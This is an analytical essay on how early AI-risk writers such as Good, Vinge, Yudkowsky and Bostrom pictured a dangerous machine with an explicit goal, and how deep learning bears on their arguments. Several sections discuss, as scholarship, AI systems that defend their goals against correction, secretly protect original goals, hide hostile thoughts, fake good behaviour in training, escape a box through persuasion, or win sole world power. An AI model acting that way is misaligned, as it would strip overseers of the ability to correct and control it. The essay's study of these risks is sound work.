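# How early AI-risk writing pictured the dangerous machine, and what deep learning changed

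## The early writers, their terms and the AI of their time

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems more capable than people will cause human extinction or permanently end human control over the future. Fiction has long told such stories, but the subject took shape as a body of argument mainly between about 2000 and 2010, when a small group of writers tried to work out what a machine of greater than human intelligence would do. The machine they usually described had an explicit goal and could rewrite its own code, and they thought it likely to become the only real power in the world. AI developers have since turned to training large neural networks on data and feedback instead of writing out the rules of behaviour themselves. People in the field still disagree about how much of the early argument applies to such systems. The answer depends on what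 kind of machine each part of the argument requires.

### The people and the institutions

Most of the later writers start from an idea of I. J. Good, a British statistician. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

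Good wrote little about that condition. He opened his article by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he valued it at far more than the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, "although the sign is uncertain".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, worried much more about the condition. His bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, dates his first printed piece on the subject to January 1983, but the best-known version is a talk for a NASA symposium ten years later. In that talk, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used "the Singularity" for the point at which intelligence greater than ours starts to drive progress and our existing models of the world stop working. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He described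 four routes to it: AI, computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind.

Vinge named human extinction as one possible result and argued that two remedies would fail. A locked-up machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would sooner or later come up with "helpful advice" that set it free. Building in rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine weaker, and competition would favour unrestricted ones. In these objections he considers speed and competition but hardly discusses how the machine works inside.

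The first organisation devoted to AI risk was founded to bring about smarter-than-human AI faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, started the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. By the institute's own account, its aim changed between 2000 and 2003, when Yudkowsky realized that getting such a machine to share human values would be a problem in its own right. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a design study of nearly book length, dates from this period. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean both AI that reliably benefits humans and the project of designing it. In January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It said the new name was meant to avoid confusion with Singularity University, which had just bought the institute's annual conference (MIRI, 2013).

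Nick Bostrom, a Swedish academic philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Some years earlier he had defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro joined the discussion late in the decade. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that even AI systems with harmless goals would behave harmfully unless their designers took great care. One critic of the group was Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a research associate of Bostrom's institute. Hanson doubted that a single AI project would suddenly outrun everyone else, and MIRI later collected his long argument with Yudkowsky as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

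### What AI looked like around 2000

People wrote the famous AI systems of the time by hand. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through possible moves and replies, scored the resulting positions with a formula its makers had tuned, and played the move that led to the best score. Other projects tried to write down knowledge. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) described CYC, an encyclopedia-like store of facts with a program for drawing inferences from them, which a team had "spoon-fed" for more than a decade. He did not think CYC would persuade any sceptic that superintelligence was near.

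Neural networks also existed, but they were small. They are programs made of layers of simple units, with an adjustable number, called a weight, on each connection. Bostrom wrote that the usual training method, backpropagation, worked for networks of up to a few thousand units but "doesn't scale well", because training time rose steeply with size. It also needed a precise error signal for every output, and he could not see where such a signal would come from outside a few specialised tasks. Geoffrey Hinton, who kept working on neural networks, recalls in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning* that in the 1990s other methods were easier for a novice to apply and did as well or better on many problems, so interest in neural networks died. It had not returned by the autumn of 2008. In Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a graduate student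 who took Princeton's AI course that term recalls getting the impression that neural networks "had become a backwater".

No system of the period picked up general abilities from a large body of data, so anyone writing about superintelligence had to guess at the missing method. The institute's paper *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight" and that faster chips alone would not solve it. It also listed enormous datasets and cheaper computation among the advantages that earlier researchers had lacked. This was a fair reading of the evidence in 2010, but although new insights did help, much of the later progress came from making networks larger. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) dates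 the change to 2012, when better hardware let researchers scale up networks of a type invented decades earlier.

Not all the early writers expected a hand-written mind, though. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He expected it to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, and thought teaching it would be like teaching a child. Bostrom's definition left open how a superintelligence would be built, and Bostrom (1998) said explicitly in *FAQ* that it could be a classical AI, a neural network or some combination. He preferred to copy the brain's learning rules and let the machine learn from cameras, microphones and contact with people. As "a wild guess", he thought neuroscience might know enough for this by 2012. Deep learning broke through that year, but using backpropagation, the method he had doubted.

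### Utility functions and explicit goals

Much of the early argument uses vocabulary from economics and statistics. A utility function assigns every possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. An expected utility maximizer is an agent that always picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by their probability.

The designer of a delivery robot gives a score of 10 to a parcel that arrives on time, 8 to one that arrives late and 0 to one that goes missing. On the motorway, a parcel has an 80% chance of arriving on time and a 20% chance of going missing. On the back road, parcels never go missing, but half arrive late. The expected utility of the motorway is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and that of the back road is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9, so the robot takes the back road. If somebody changes the scores so that a missing parcel gets 10 and the other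 two outcomes get 0, the expected utility of the motorway becomes 0.2 × 10 = 2 and that of the back road becomes 0, so the robot takes the motorway.

The robot's map, its probabilities and its rule for choosing are exactly the same in both cases. The table of three numbers is an explicit goal, or goal slot, which is a distinct place in a machine's design that holds its final goal and could hold a different one while the rest stays the same. A customer couldn't tell which table the robot holds from its skill at finding routes, and would have to look at the table itself.

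Yudkowsky and colleagues had this kind of inspection in mind when they wrote about Deep Blue. Inspecting the program might well have revealed that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones, though it could not have shown anyone whether Deep Blue would beat Kasparov. They hoped for the same sort of guarantee about a far more powerful machine, one that would firmly establish what the machine was trying to do but not how things would turn out.

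Having an explicit goal is different from being an expected utility maximizer, though the two are easily confused. An explicit goal is part of how a machine is built, whereas an agent can count as a maximizer through its behaviour alone, because its choices might fit a table of numbers that it doesn't store anywhere. The early writers had respectable reasons for using the mathematics of expected utility. Good noted in 1965 that the "principle of rationality" could mean the advice to maximize expected utility, but he immediately added that a real reasoner also has to account for the effort of thinking. Burden and colleagues point out that AI research in the 2000s was moving towards models of rational agents that maximize expected value, but also that people, the most generally intelligent creatures known, do not obviously behave that way.

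A seed AI is an early AI built to improve its own design, with the expectation that it will grow into a far more capable one. Yudkowsky's default scenario in 2001 was a single seed AI that went through a hard takeoff, a rise to superintelligence within weeks or hours.

### Bostrom's singleton

If one machine did pull that far ahead, the result would be an example of what Bostrom called a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) applied the term to any world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency's powers would include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. The word has since come to suggest machine tyranny, which is not part of his definition.

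A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine strong enough that nothing else could thwart it. Bostrom also counted cases with no ruler. If every advanced culture came to share the same basic values, those cultures together would be an agency in his broad sense. So would a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers treated one another better than they treated outsiders, provided it was detailed enough to coordinate what the world did. A world government on Earth would not qualify while independent space colonies lay within reach. A singleton could contain any number of people and groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does.

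These arrangements can all solve coordination problems on a global scale, which Bostrom found attractive. A singleton could stop arms races and prevent a scramble for the resources of space of the kind Hanson had modelled in 1998. But Bostrom wrote that singletons could be "good, bad, or neutral", and he acknowledged that a bad one would not face the pressures that can correct a state today. A state that ruins its economy now loses ground to its neighbours, and some of its people leave.

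Bostrom thought it "more likely true than not" that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He based this mostly on the historical growth of political units from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. Better surveillance and lie detection might help this process, while cryptography might hinder it. The historical evidence seems thin, because it comes from only one planet and the number of sovereign states rose steeply during the twentieth century. This part of the argument does not depend on AI. Bostrom presents a decisive lead in AI as one of several routes to a singleton, along with molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) and the slow growth of political support after some catastrophe. The prediction that one self-improving machine will take over is much narrower, and it needs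 its own premises about how quickly such a machine would improve.

### How developers make an AI system now

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. A large network contains billions of weights, which start out random, so its output is noise at first. Training improves it in small steps. The training program runs an example through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the output was from the right answer. Backpropagation then works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and the program nudges each weight in the direction that lowers it. This procedure is called gradient descent. In *Deep learning*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare it to a hilly landscape in which each point is one setting of all the weights, the height is the error, and training moves downhill.

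Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents, are first pretrained on text. The network reads an enormous quantity of writing and at each point predicts the next word or part of a word. This avoids Bostrom's old worry about error signals, because the text itself contains the right answer. To predict well, the network has to learn a good deal about grammar, facts and how people reason, and Burden and colleagues remark on how general the resulting abilities turned out to be.

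A model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further with human feedback. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which one they would prefer, and gradient descent adjusts the model towards answers with a high predicted rating. Developers also train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programs that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training (quoted in *AI Safety*, 2026).

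No line in such a system sets out the goal as the parcel robot's table did. The code that runs a finished model is fairly short and mostly describes how to multiply the weights and pass the results from layer to layer. The same code can run a helpful model or a malicious one, depending on the weights. Developers do write down things that look like goals, including the formula for the loss, guidelines for the people who rate answers, and plain-language instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts. But the training program uses the loss to change the weights, and the finished model does not use it when it acts. The instructions are one more piece of input, and whether the model follows them depends on the weights. Nobody wrote the weights or can read them the way a programmer could read Deep Blue's code.

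A trained system could still pursue something quite consistently, as people do without a line of code that states their goals. But, at least for now, it has no written goal that people could find, read and, if necessary, replace to make it safe. This doesn't affect Good's intelligence explosion, which requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines. That machine could be a network or a hand-written program. The early texts mix arguments that depend on how the machine is built with arguments that don't, often on the same page.

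## A designed mind with an explicit goal

*Creating Friendly AI* gives a detailed early account of how a machine with goals would decide what to do. Yudkowsky started with behaviour. His first example was a thermostat, which steers a room towards 73 degrees by turning on the air conditioning at 74 and the heating at 72. He suggested that a system shows it has a goal when its different actions lead to the same result. A machine that adds 5 to 62 might simply add 5 to everything. But if it then adds 4 to 63 and 2 to 65, an observer will guess from its behaviour alone that its goal is 67, and predict that it will add 3 to 64.

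On his account, a mind also holds one picture of the world as it is and another of the world as desired. It predicts where each available action would lead and picks the action it expects to produce the desired world. He called this goal-oriented cognition and thought that any real-world AI would use it. The machine's choice depends on its beliefs as much as on its goal. For example, a mind that wants a wet sponge but believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire.

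### Supergoals and subgoals

A machine pursues a supergoal for its own sake, and a subgoal only because it predicts that the subgoal will serve a supergoal. People pursue subgoals too when they open the car door to get into the car, get into the car to drive to work, and drive to work to earn money. Deep Blue counted pieces when it judged a chess position, although pieces matter in chess only as a means to winning.

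Yudkowsky regarded subgoals as a convenience that a machine with enough computing power could do without. It could work out how well every possible action would serve the supergoal. Without that much power, real machines have to store intermediate results. In *Frontiers of Friendly AI*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2000) had already written that subgoals have "no programmatic status" and are just "commonly used way-stations" on the route to the supergoal.

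He illustrated the distinction with an imaginary planet where politics revolves around which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters favour the right and the Sinisters the left, but both ultimately want fewer accidents, so their disagreement is a factual one about which side is safer. A friendly traffic controller would send cars to whichever side has fewer accidents. If Dexter programmers had made driving on the right a supergoal, the controller would keep sending cars to the right whatever the accident statistics showed.

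Even a rule that looks unconditional can be a subgoal. Some people always leave for the airport 30 minutes early, including on days when they are sure they won't need the time. They can't foresee every delay, and they would rather lose half an hour than miss the flight and perhaps the purpose of the trip. The habit serves their goals over many trips, though it often looks pointless on a given day.

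### How desirability moves through the system

If B is desirable and the machine predicts that A leads to B, then A becomes desirable too, for as long as B stays desirable and the prediction holds. Yudkowsky wrote that desirability "backpropagates" along these links, from B back to A, but he did not mean the procedure that adjusts the weights of a neural network.

In his worked example, the machine has to choose between A and not-A. It scores A at 23.75 and not-A at 8.94, so it chooses A. The net desirability of A is 23.75 − 8.94 = 14.81. If the machine can't bring about A directly, but some event E has an 83% chance of leading to it, then E becomes a subgoal of A, with a desirability of 0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29.

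The machine subtracts 8.94 because it would get that much without A. The expected-utility arithmetic used for the parcel robot gives the same answer. If E happens, the machine has an 83% chance of A and a 17% chance of not-A, for an expected utility of 0.83 × 23.75 + 0.17 × 8.94 = 21.23. If E doesn't happen, and nothing else leads to A, the machine gets 8.94. E is therefore worth 21.23 − 8.94 = 12.29.

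Part of A's score comes from a further goal, B. Yudkowsky next lowered the desirability of B to 10, which reduces the score of A to 19. The net desirability of A becomes 19 − 8.94 = 10.06, and that of E becomes 0.83 × 10.06 = 8.35. E still has an 83% chance of leading to A, but its desirability falls by about a third because of the change to B, two links away.

If B lost so much value that A scored only 5, the net desirability would be −3.94 for A and −3.27 for E. The machine would then choose not-A and have a reason to prevent the event it had been trying to bring about.

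Changing the top goal of such a system changes the machine's goals at every level below it, but not its knowledge or its skill at prediction. This is attractive if the top goal is right, because nobody has to list forbidden subgoals, but if it is wrong, all of the machine's competence serves the wrong end. Yudkowsky thought the exact desirability values mattered little. People get by with a rough sense of how desirable things are, and he saw no obvious gain in intelligence from tracking desirability to nineteen decimal places.

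Yudkowsky had noticed a difficulty with this arrangement in 2000. Most of what a machine learns concerns its subgoals. The best way to play chess, for example, doesn't obviously depend on whether the player's supergoal is friendly or hostile. As the machine gained experience, it would build up much knowledge around the subgoals, while the supergoal stayed "crystalline and brittle". Yudkowsky asked whether later versions of the machine might come to give the subgoals priority. He set this as an exercise for the other members of the list and held back his own solution.

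Something similar has happened to people. In evolutionary terms, sex is a means to having children, but people want it for itself and use contraception. In another mailing-list message, *Re: AI: This is how we do it*, Yudkowsky (2002) attributed this to evolution having "instructed" people to do certain things without "telling us why", and apologised for the anthropomorphic language.

### Why a good supergoal was not enough

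A bare system of supergoals and subgoals would also defend its first supergoal, whatever that was. The machine would judge any proposed change by its current supergoal, which it would be less likely to achieve if it stopped pursuing it. In the 2002 message Yudkowsky feared that, without some additional complexity, goals would be "automatically, eternally, and absolutely stable", even where people would find them stupid and wrong. In his message of 2000 he had already asked how programmers, who will make mistakes in an early AI or change their minds, could get it to let them change its goals. He also asked how they might detect an AI that had worked out that it must protect its original goals in secret.

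His answer was to build a machine that treats its own supergoals as possibly mistaken. It would treat its current goals as an approximation to something outside itself, much as a belief approximates a fact. A programmer who said "oops" would be giving the machine information about its real target, so it would have a reason to accept the correction.

*Creating Friendly AI* divides the work of building a friendly AI into content, acquisition and structure. Content is the problem of building an AI that makes a particular decision correctly, acquisition is the problem of building one that can learn what is friendly, and structure is the problem of building one that wants to learn it. For an AI that runs a city's traffic lights, good content includes the rule that it should not hold up an ambulance to improve the average journey time. With good acquisition, it can work out from this case that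 a fire engine deserves the same treatment. With good structure, it accepts these rules as corrections even though they make its average journey time worse.

Yudkowsky thought people spent too much time on content. He dismissed "endless lists of proscriptions for hapless AIs to follow" as a substitute for the rest of the work. He thought that with a good enough structure, programmers with no formal theory of ethics might succeed just by answering the AI's questions about hypothetical cases and explaining their reasons. He didn't expect anyone to do it that way, because anyone able to design the structure would have strong ideas about content too.

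Yudkowsky wrote that acquisition was probably harder than structure in absolute terms. But AI researchers would have to solve the general problem of learning anyway, because an AI that couldn't learn well would never become intelligent enough to need friendliness. They had no such reason to build a machine that wants to use its learning to find out what is friendly. That problem was unique to Friendly AI, so structure was the hard part only in the sense that nobody else was going to solve it.

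Yudkowsky considered programmer error "nearly certain", so he wanted a design that could recover from it. Ideally, the AI would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. Much of the later dispute about language models concerns the difference between being able to learn what people want and being inclined to act on it.

### The paperclip maximizer

The most famous machine in this literature, the paperclip maximizer, has no such structure for correcting its goals. Bostrom (2003) described it in two short passages of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the first in a list of ways a superintelligence might differ from people. He thought it plausible that a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its supergoal and no wish to rebel. He thought it equally possible to have one that cared only about making as many paperclips as possible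 and would fight "with all its might" against any change to that goal. He used the example to illustrate that an artificial mind need not share human motives.

Later in the paper, Bostrom explained how such a machine might come about. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the resulting superintelligence turns first the whole Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. He assumed that the first superintelligence might well have no rivals and could defeat any attempt to stop it, so it could destroy people without hating them.

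The outcome also depends on the machine's design, which gives it only one final goal, making paperclips. If it also valued human lives, it would have to weigh them against paperclips, and the result would depend on the weights. Having several goals would not by itself protect people, because human lives might not be among the things the machine values.

The goal also has no upper limit. A machine that has to make as many paperclips as possible could always make more by building another factory. If it only had to make a thousand, it would have much less reason to take over the planet. It might still have some reason if it maximized the probability of having made a thousand, since it could always use more resources to check its count.

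Finally, the goal is in place from the start and never changes. Bostrom gave an argument for this that he called elementary. Suppose an agent's top goal is X, and it considers replacing that goal with Y. It judges the change by how well it would serve X. An agent that stops wanting X will usually bring about less of it, so a rational agent will decline to change. Bostrom saw this as a reason for hope. A friend would not try to become someone who wants to hurt you, and a superintelligence that began with a friendly top goal could similarly be relied on not to remove it deliberately.

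Bostrom immediately limited the argument to a superintelligence with "a definite, declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal". It need not apply to people, who have a "complicated evolved mental ecology" of competing drives, plans and ideals, and may have no top goal at all. He thought this was a good reason for engineers to give a superintelligence an explicit top goal, because that structure would preserve a good goal. It would also preserve a bad one, as the paperclip story shows. Yudkowsky tried to get stability without that drawback by designing a machine that treats its goals as an approximation.

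Yudkowsky had also mentioned an AI that makes endless paperclips, in a message to the Extropians mailing list in March 2003. Bostrom presented his paper that summer but must have written it earlier, so it is unclear who had the idea first. The two men later described its lesson differently. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong, Yudkowsky later said the original point was about an AI that people had not told to make paperclips. They give it some other goal, and its internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to them.

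That version fits a trained system much better because nobody has to write down a bad goal, though the machine must still end up with a single unlimited one. Yudkowsky gave his explanation long after the event, and his brief remark from 2003 doesn't make clear what he meant at the time. Bostrom's published text plainly describes a design mistake. But by 2004 Yudkowsky was writing about goals that an AI might pick up in training, including one that tiny smiley faces would satisfy.

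### Boxes, goals and "goal slots"

Yudkowsky drew the worked example as a diagram of boxes and lines, which can easily suggest a machine that keeps its goals in labelled compartments. He added a note asking readers not to worry about the diagram's "classical-AI look". Labelling a box "Goal B" did not mean that Goal B was a data structure. It might be "a complex of memories and abstracted experiences". He wrote that the diagram resembled an AI's thoughts in the way that a flowchart resembles a programmer's mind.

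He also considered humans, but saw no clear place to locate their supergoals. Depending on how one looked at the system, the supergoals could be stated philosophical aims, emotions, or pain and pleasure, and he called this a "godawful mess."

These remarks answer part of the criticism. A supergoal could be spread across many memories and still function as a box, as long as something fairly stable at the root passes desirability down to the rest. The arithmetic requires such a root. But humans get a great deal done without an obvious one, so a capable mind doesn't have to work this way.

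The phrase "goal slot" seems to belong to the later debate. Early writers used terms such as "supergoal", "top goal" and "goal system". "Goal slot" has no clear originator, but it was already in use in online discussions of AI safety by early 2023. Critics now quote the definition in *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training. Carlsmith describes a view implied by some analyses, in which a model has a "goal-achieving engine" that is cleanly separable from its "goal slot", so that changing the slot's contents would immediately redirect the engine towards the new goal.

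Carlsmith noticed that other writers described a mind with an explicit goal, an arrangement he called "clean" goal-directedness. He contrasted it with a "messy" kind, which comes from a tangle of impulses, desires and rules of thumb that particular situations set off. In a messy system, it is hard to separate final goals from subgoals, or goals from beliefs and abilities.

The idea of an interchangeable goal is older than the phrase, and readers may associate it with the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used that name for the claim that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, and the goal almost none on its intelligence. The thesis is about which minds are possible, so it could be true even if no machine's goal could be swapped and each combination required building a new machine from scratch.

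Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argued that training is unlikely to produce goal slots because they are inefficient. A machine that is ready to pursue any goal has to keep knowledge that is useless for its current goal, and it can't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. Developers generally get better results from training a whole network for a task than from assembling one out of separately trained modules.

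Belrose and Pope also doubted that a system's explicit objective is much help in predicting what it will do. In their example, a hospital's language model proposes several plans for an operation. A second program, trained on past cases, estimates the chance that each plan will lead to a malpractice suit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If the hospital greatly increased the number of proposals, Belrose and Pope expected the system to find plans that fool the second program, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They didn't expect it to find a plan to blackmail the hospital's management into cancelling all surgery.

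That seems right for their system, which compares plans with past plans and has no model of what would happen if the staff carried them out. The machine in *Creating Friendly AI* does predict the consequences of its actions. So an explicit objective seems much less dangerous on its own than in a machine that can also work out how to advance it across many domains.

An experiment in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) shows how hard it can be to find a goal in a trained system. The researchers trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks. They then trained another program to identify a network's task from its raw weights alone, and it did no better than chance. Their explanation is that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. This is weak evidence about large models, because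 sorting points into two groups barely counts as a goal and a better method of reading the weights might succeed. Nobody would need such a method to find the parcel robot's goal, which is a table of three numbers.

### Assumptions for the worst case

*Creating Friendly AI* contains two tables of assumptions that Yudkowsky considered "conservative", and he used the word as an engineer would. When someone forecasts the income of a toll bridge, it is conservative to assume half the expected traffic. When someone designs the bridge, it is conservative to assume ten times the expected traffic, mostly fifteen-ton trucks. The designers of a Friendly AI should therefore prepare for conditions that a cautious forecaster would call extreme. The main contrasts are these:

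| Matter | Too optimistic to rely on | What to design for |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The AI takes months or years to pass the human level | It reaches superintelligence in weeks or hours |
| Human involvement | The AI needs people's help to improve itself | It changes its own design quickly, without human input |
| Balance of power | The AI has to cooperate with people to succeed | It has its own advanced nanotechnology and need not bargain |
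| Second chances | Someone can pull the plug on the first version | The first version must contain no unrecoverable error |
| What people can see | People can observe the AI's thinking | Its thinking is opaque, and it could probably hide hostile thoughts |
| What the AI can change | "Self-opaque neural nets" that can't fully rewrite their goals or resist changes | The AI understands its goal system and can change it at will |
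| Number of AIs | One | Many different ones, any of which could do severe damage |
| The programmers | They have completely understood the problem | They make fundamental philosophical errors |

Yudkowsky partly justified this approach by the stakes. An AI with advanced nanotechnology could affect billions of lives, while one that controls traffic could affect only a few million. On a strict count of lives, a 0.1% chance of the first deserves as much weight as the certainty of the second. He did not accept the strict count but thought the point behind it was valid.

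The right-hand column is therefore only partly a forecast. He thought the very fast rise was the most likely course of events, but on other points he expected things to go better than the column assumes. For instance, he thought AI would at first run on fairly ordinary multiprocessor computers, but he still wanted friendliness to survive on unreliable hardware in which radiation flips stray bits. A single AI was his default scenario, and it appears here as the easier case. This doesn't fit well with the later impression that early writers feared a lone machine above everything else.

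The two rows on opacity cover whether people can see into the machine and whether it can see into itself. If people can't see into a machine, they can't check its goals, and Yudkowsky told designers to prepare for that. A machine that can't see into itself is less worrying, because it will find it hard to redesign its own goals or to stop its programmers from changing them. Present-day networks are largely opaque in both ways, since neither people nor the model can simply look up its goals in its weights. By the standards of 2001, this is bad for developers who want to check a model's goals, but somewhat reassuring about the model's ability to change or protect them.

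### A danger that nobody had to design

By 2004, haphazardly built AI had moved to the top of a list of ways to destroy humanity. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on what a Friendly AI should aim for, Yudkowsky (2004) compared building one with "the easier problem of wiping out the human species". To cause extinction, he wrote, people would only have to try designs until they found a few things that worked, "not necessarily understanding why they work", and combine them into an AI that improved itself.

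Directed evolution was another easy route on the list, as was a correct theory of self-improvement used by people who misunderstood the goal they had chosen. More computing power would also make a disaster easier to cause, because it makes blind search more productive and so reduces the brilliance needed. He wrote that it "helps not at all" with Friendly AI.

Two years later he described the same danger in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). Yudkowsky (2006) imagined an AI that arises from an "accretion of working algorithms", whose makers have "no deep understanding of how the combined system works". They believe it will be friendly but can't describe in detail what would make it so. He compared them to alchemists, and made the same comparison for early researchers who had expected a layered network trained by backpropagation to be intelligent.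 He thought ignorance was not necessarily fatal if people knew they were ignorant, and that the obvious path to catastrophe was the mistaken belief that an AI would be friendly.

He cared so much about design, he explained, because there is no general method for telling whether an arbitrary program carries out a particular function, even one as simple as multiplication. Engineers can still make chips that multiply reliably because they stick to designs they understand. Similarly, an engineer who promises that a bridge will carry thirty-ton vehicles only has to design one bridge that does, not judge every possible structure. The range of possible AI designs is enormous, and two of them, he wrote, might be "less similar to one another than you are to a petunia".

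On this view, only a safe AI had to be designed. The hierarchy of supergoals and subgoals was mainly part of a proposal for a machine that people could reason about in advance. Developers now build AI in a completely different way, but this counts against the proposal more than against the warnings. The warnings of 2004 and 2006 describe people who keep whatever works and can't fully explain why it works, which fits deep learning reasonably well. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer is misleading here because it uses a machine with a neat, designed goal to illustrate a danger that could also come from a machine without one.

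The warnings don't establish that an AI built in this way would be dangerous. The researchers whom Yudkowsky compared to alchemists were more right than he was, because large networks trained by backpropagation did become intelligent without anyone first understanding in detail how they would do it. Perhaps developers can get friendliness by tinkering too. Tinkering produced capable systems because people could see the failures and try again, but in 2001 Yudkowsky had told designers not to count on being able to do either with an unfriendly AI. A hostile machine might hide its thoughts, and the first serious mistake might be impossible to undo. How likely that is depends largely on how quickly a machine could improve itself.

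## Self-rewriting code and the single winner

A seed AI was supposed to improve quickly because it could work on itself. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI whose programmers ask it for a better way to store and retrieve memories. For the AI this is an ordinary programming task, like writing a chess program. But its own memory uses the old method, so it can install the better one in itself. It then starts the next task, which may be improving another part of its own code, with a better memory.

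Yudkowsky thought that nothing quite like self-rewriting code had existed before. Natural selection produced the human brain, and people then invented farming, writing and science. Those inventions made people far more capable but left the brain's circuitry largely unchanged. He remarked that even the inventor of Bayes's theorem could not rewrite himself to reason by it.

The ability to change oneself isn't enough, as he showed with an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. Suppose it works on its own code and becomes 20% faster, then uses the time it saves to look for more improvements. On his simplified figures, each round adds only a fifth of what the previous round added, so the compiler is 24% faster than the original after the second round, 24.8% faster after the third, and never more than 25% faster.

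Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, came closer to a seed AI. It used rules of thumb, including some for inventing and revising other rules. It became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a human before. But Lenat had to help it weed out bad rules, and eventually it stopped improving. Yudkowsky thought this was because Eurisko had no abstract knowledge of which changes were likely to help, so it searched almost blindly.

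### From self-improvement to sole power

In Yudkowsky's default scenario from 2001, a single seed AI becomes superintelligent within weeks or hours and develops nanotechnology about as fast as physical processes allow. He wrote that it would then have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world", and he considered this a direct consequence of how fast self-improvement could go.

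He argued that people tend to abuse power because they evolved to, and that a designed mind need not share the tendency, so a machine with that power would not necessarily rule. One outcome he considered was a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would act as an operating system for all the matter in human space. The Sysop would make harming anyone without their permission impossible and otherwise leave people alone. It would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, though a very unusual one.

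Self-improvement doesn't produce a single winner by itself, since several projects could improve at the same pace or share what they learned. Rapid improvement makes a small lead decisive. If two projects follow the same growth curve a week apart, and ability doubles every year, the leader is about 1% more capable. With a doubling every month the gap is 17%, and with a doubling every day the leader is 128 times as capable. With a doubling every hour, the ratio would have 51 digits. Growth would hit some limit long before that, but the rival would still be facing a finished superintelligence. Hanson said this was the hardest part to accept, because the growth was so much faster than teams' usual lead times and reaction times.

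Yudkowsky thought a takeoff of two years, rather than a week, would still support his argument. He preferred to count the steps a processor can take one after another, about 10<sup>15</sup> in a week and 10<sup>17</sup> in two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". So the slower the takeoff, the more the argument depends on secrecy. In a one-week takeoff, the AI hardly needs to hide, because anyone who noticed it would have no time to react before it won.

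The leader also has to keep its improvements from spreading to its rivals. Yudkowsky expected this to take little effort, because AI projects used such different designs that their programs couldn't exchange knowledge. Two AIs that each saw an apple for the first time would store what they had learned in different internal languages, even if they ran the same source code. Improvements to the code would be even harder to transfer to a program with a different design.

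Finally, one project must have all the abilities it needs. An AI that designs a better chip normally has to wait for somebody else's factory to make it, and the factory's owner might refuse or also sell the chip to rivals. Nanotechnology was meant to remove this dependence. A small factory that can make almost anything, including copies of itself, "swallows its own supply chain", as Yudkowsky put it.

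He accepted that nanotechnology alone might not produce a winner. Machines could learn to make 50%, 90% and then 99% of their own parts while several countries kept pace with one another. He thought the race would be much less stable once the researchers also ran on computers. If they thought 10,000 times as fast as people, a group that got an improvement fifty minutes before its rivals would have almost a year of thinking time to build on it.

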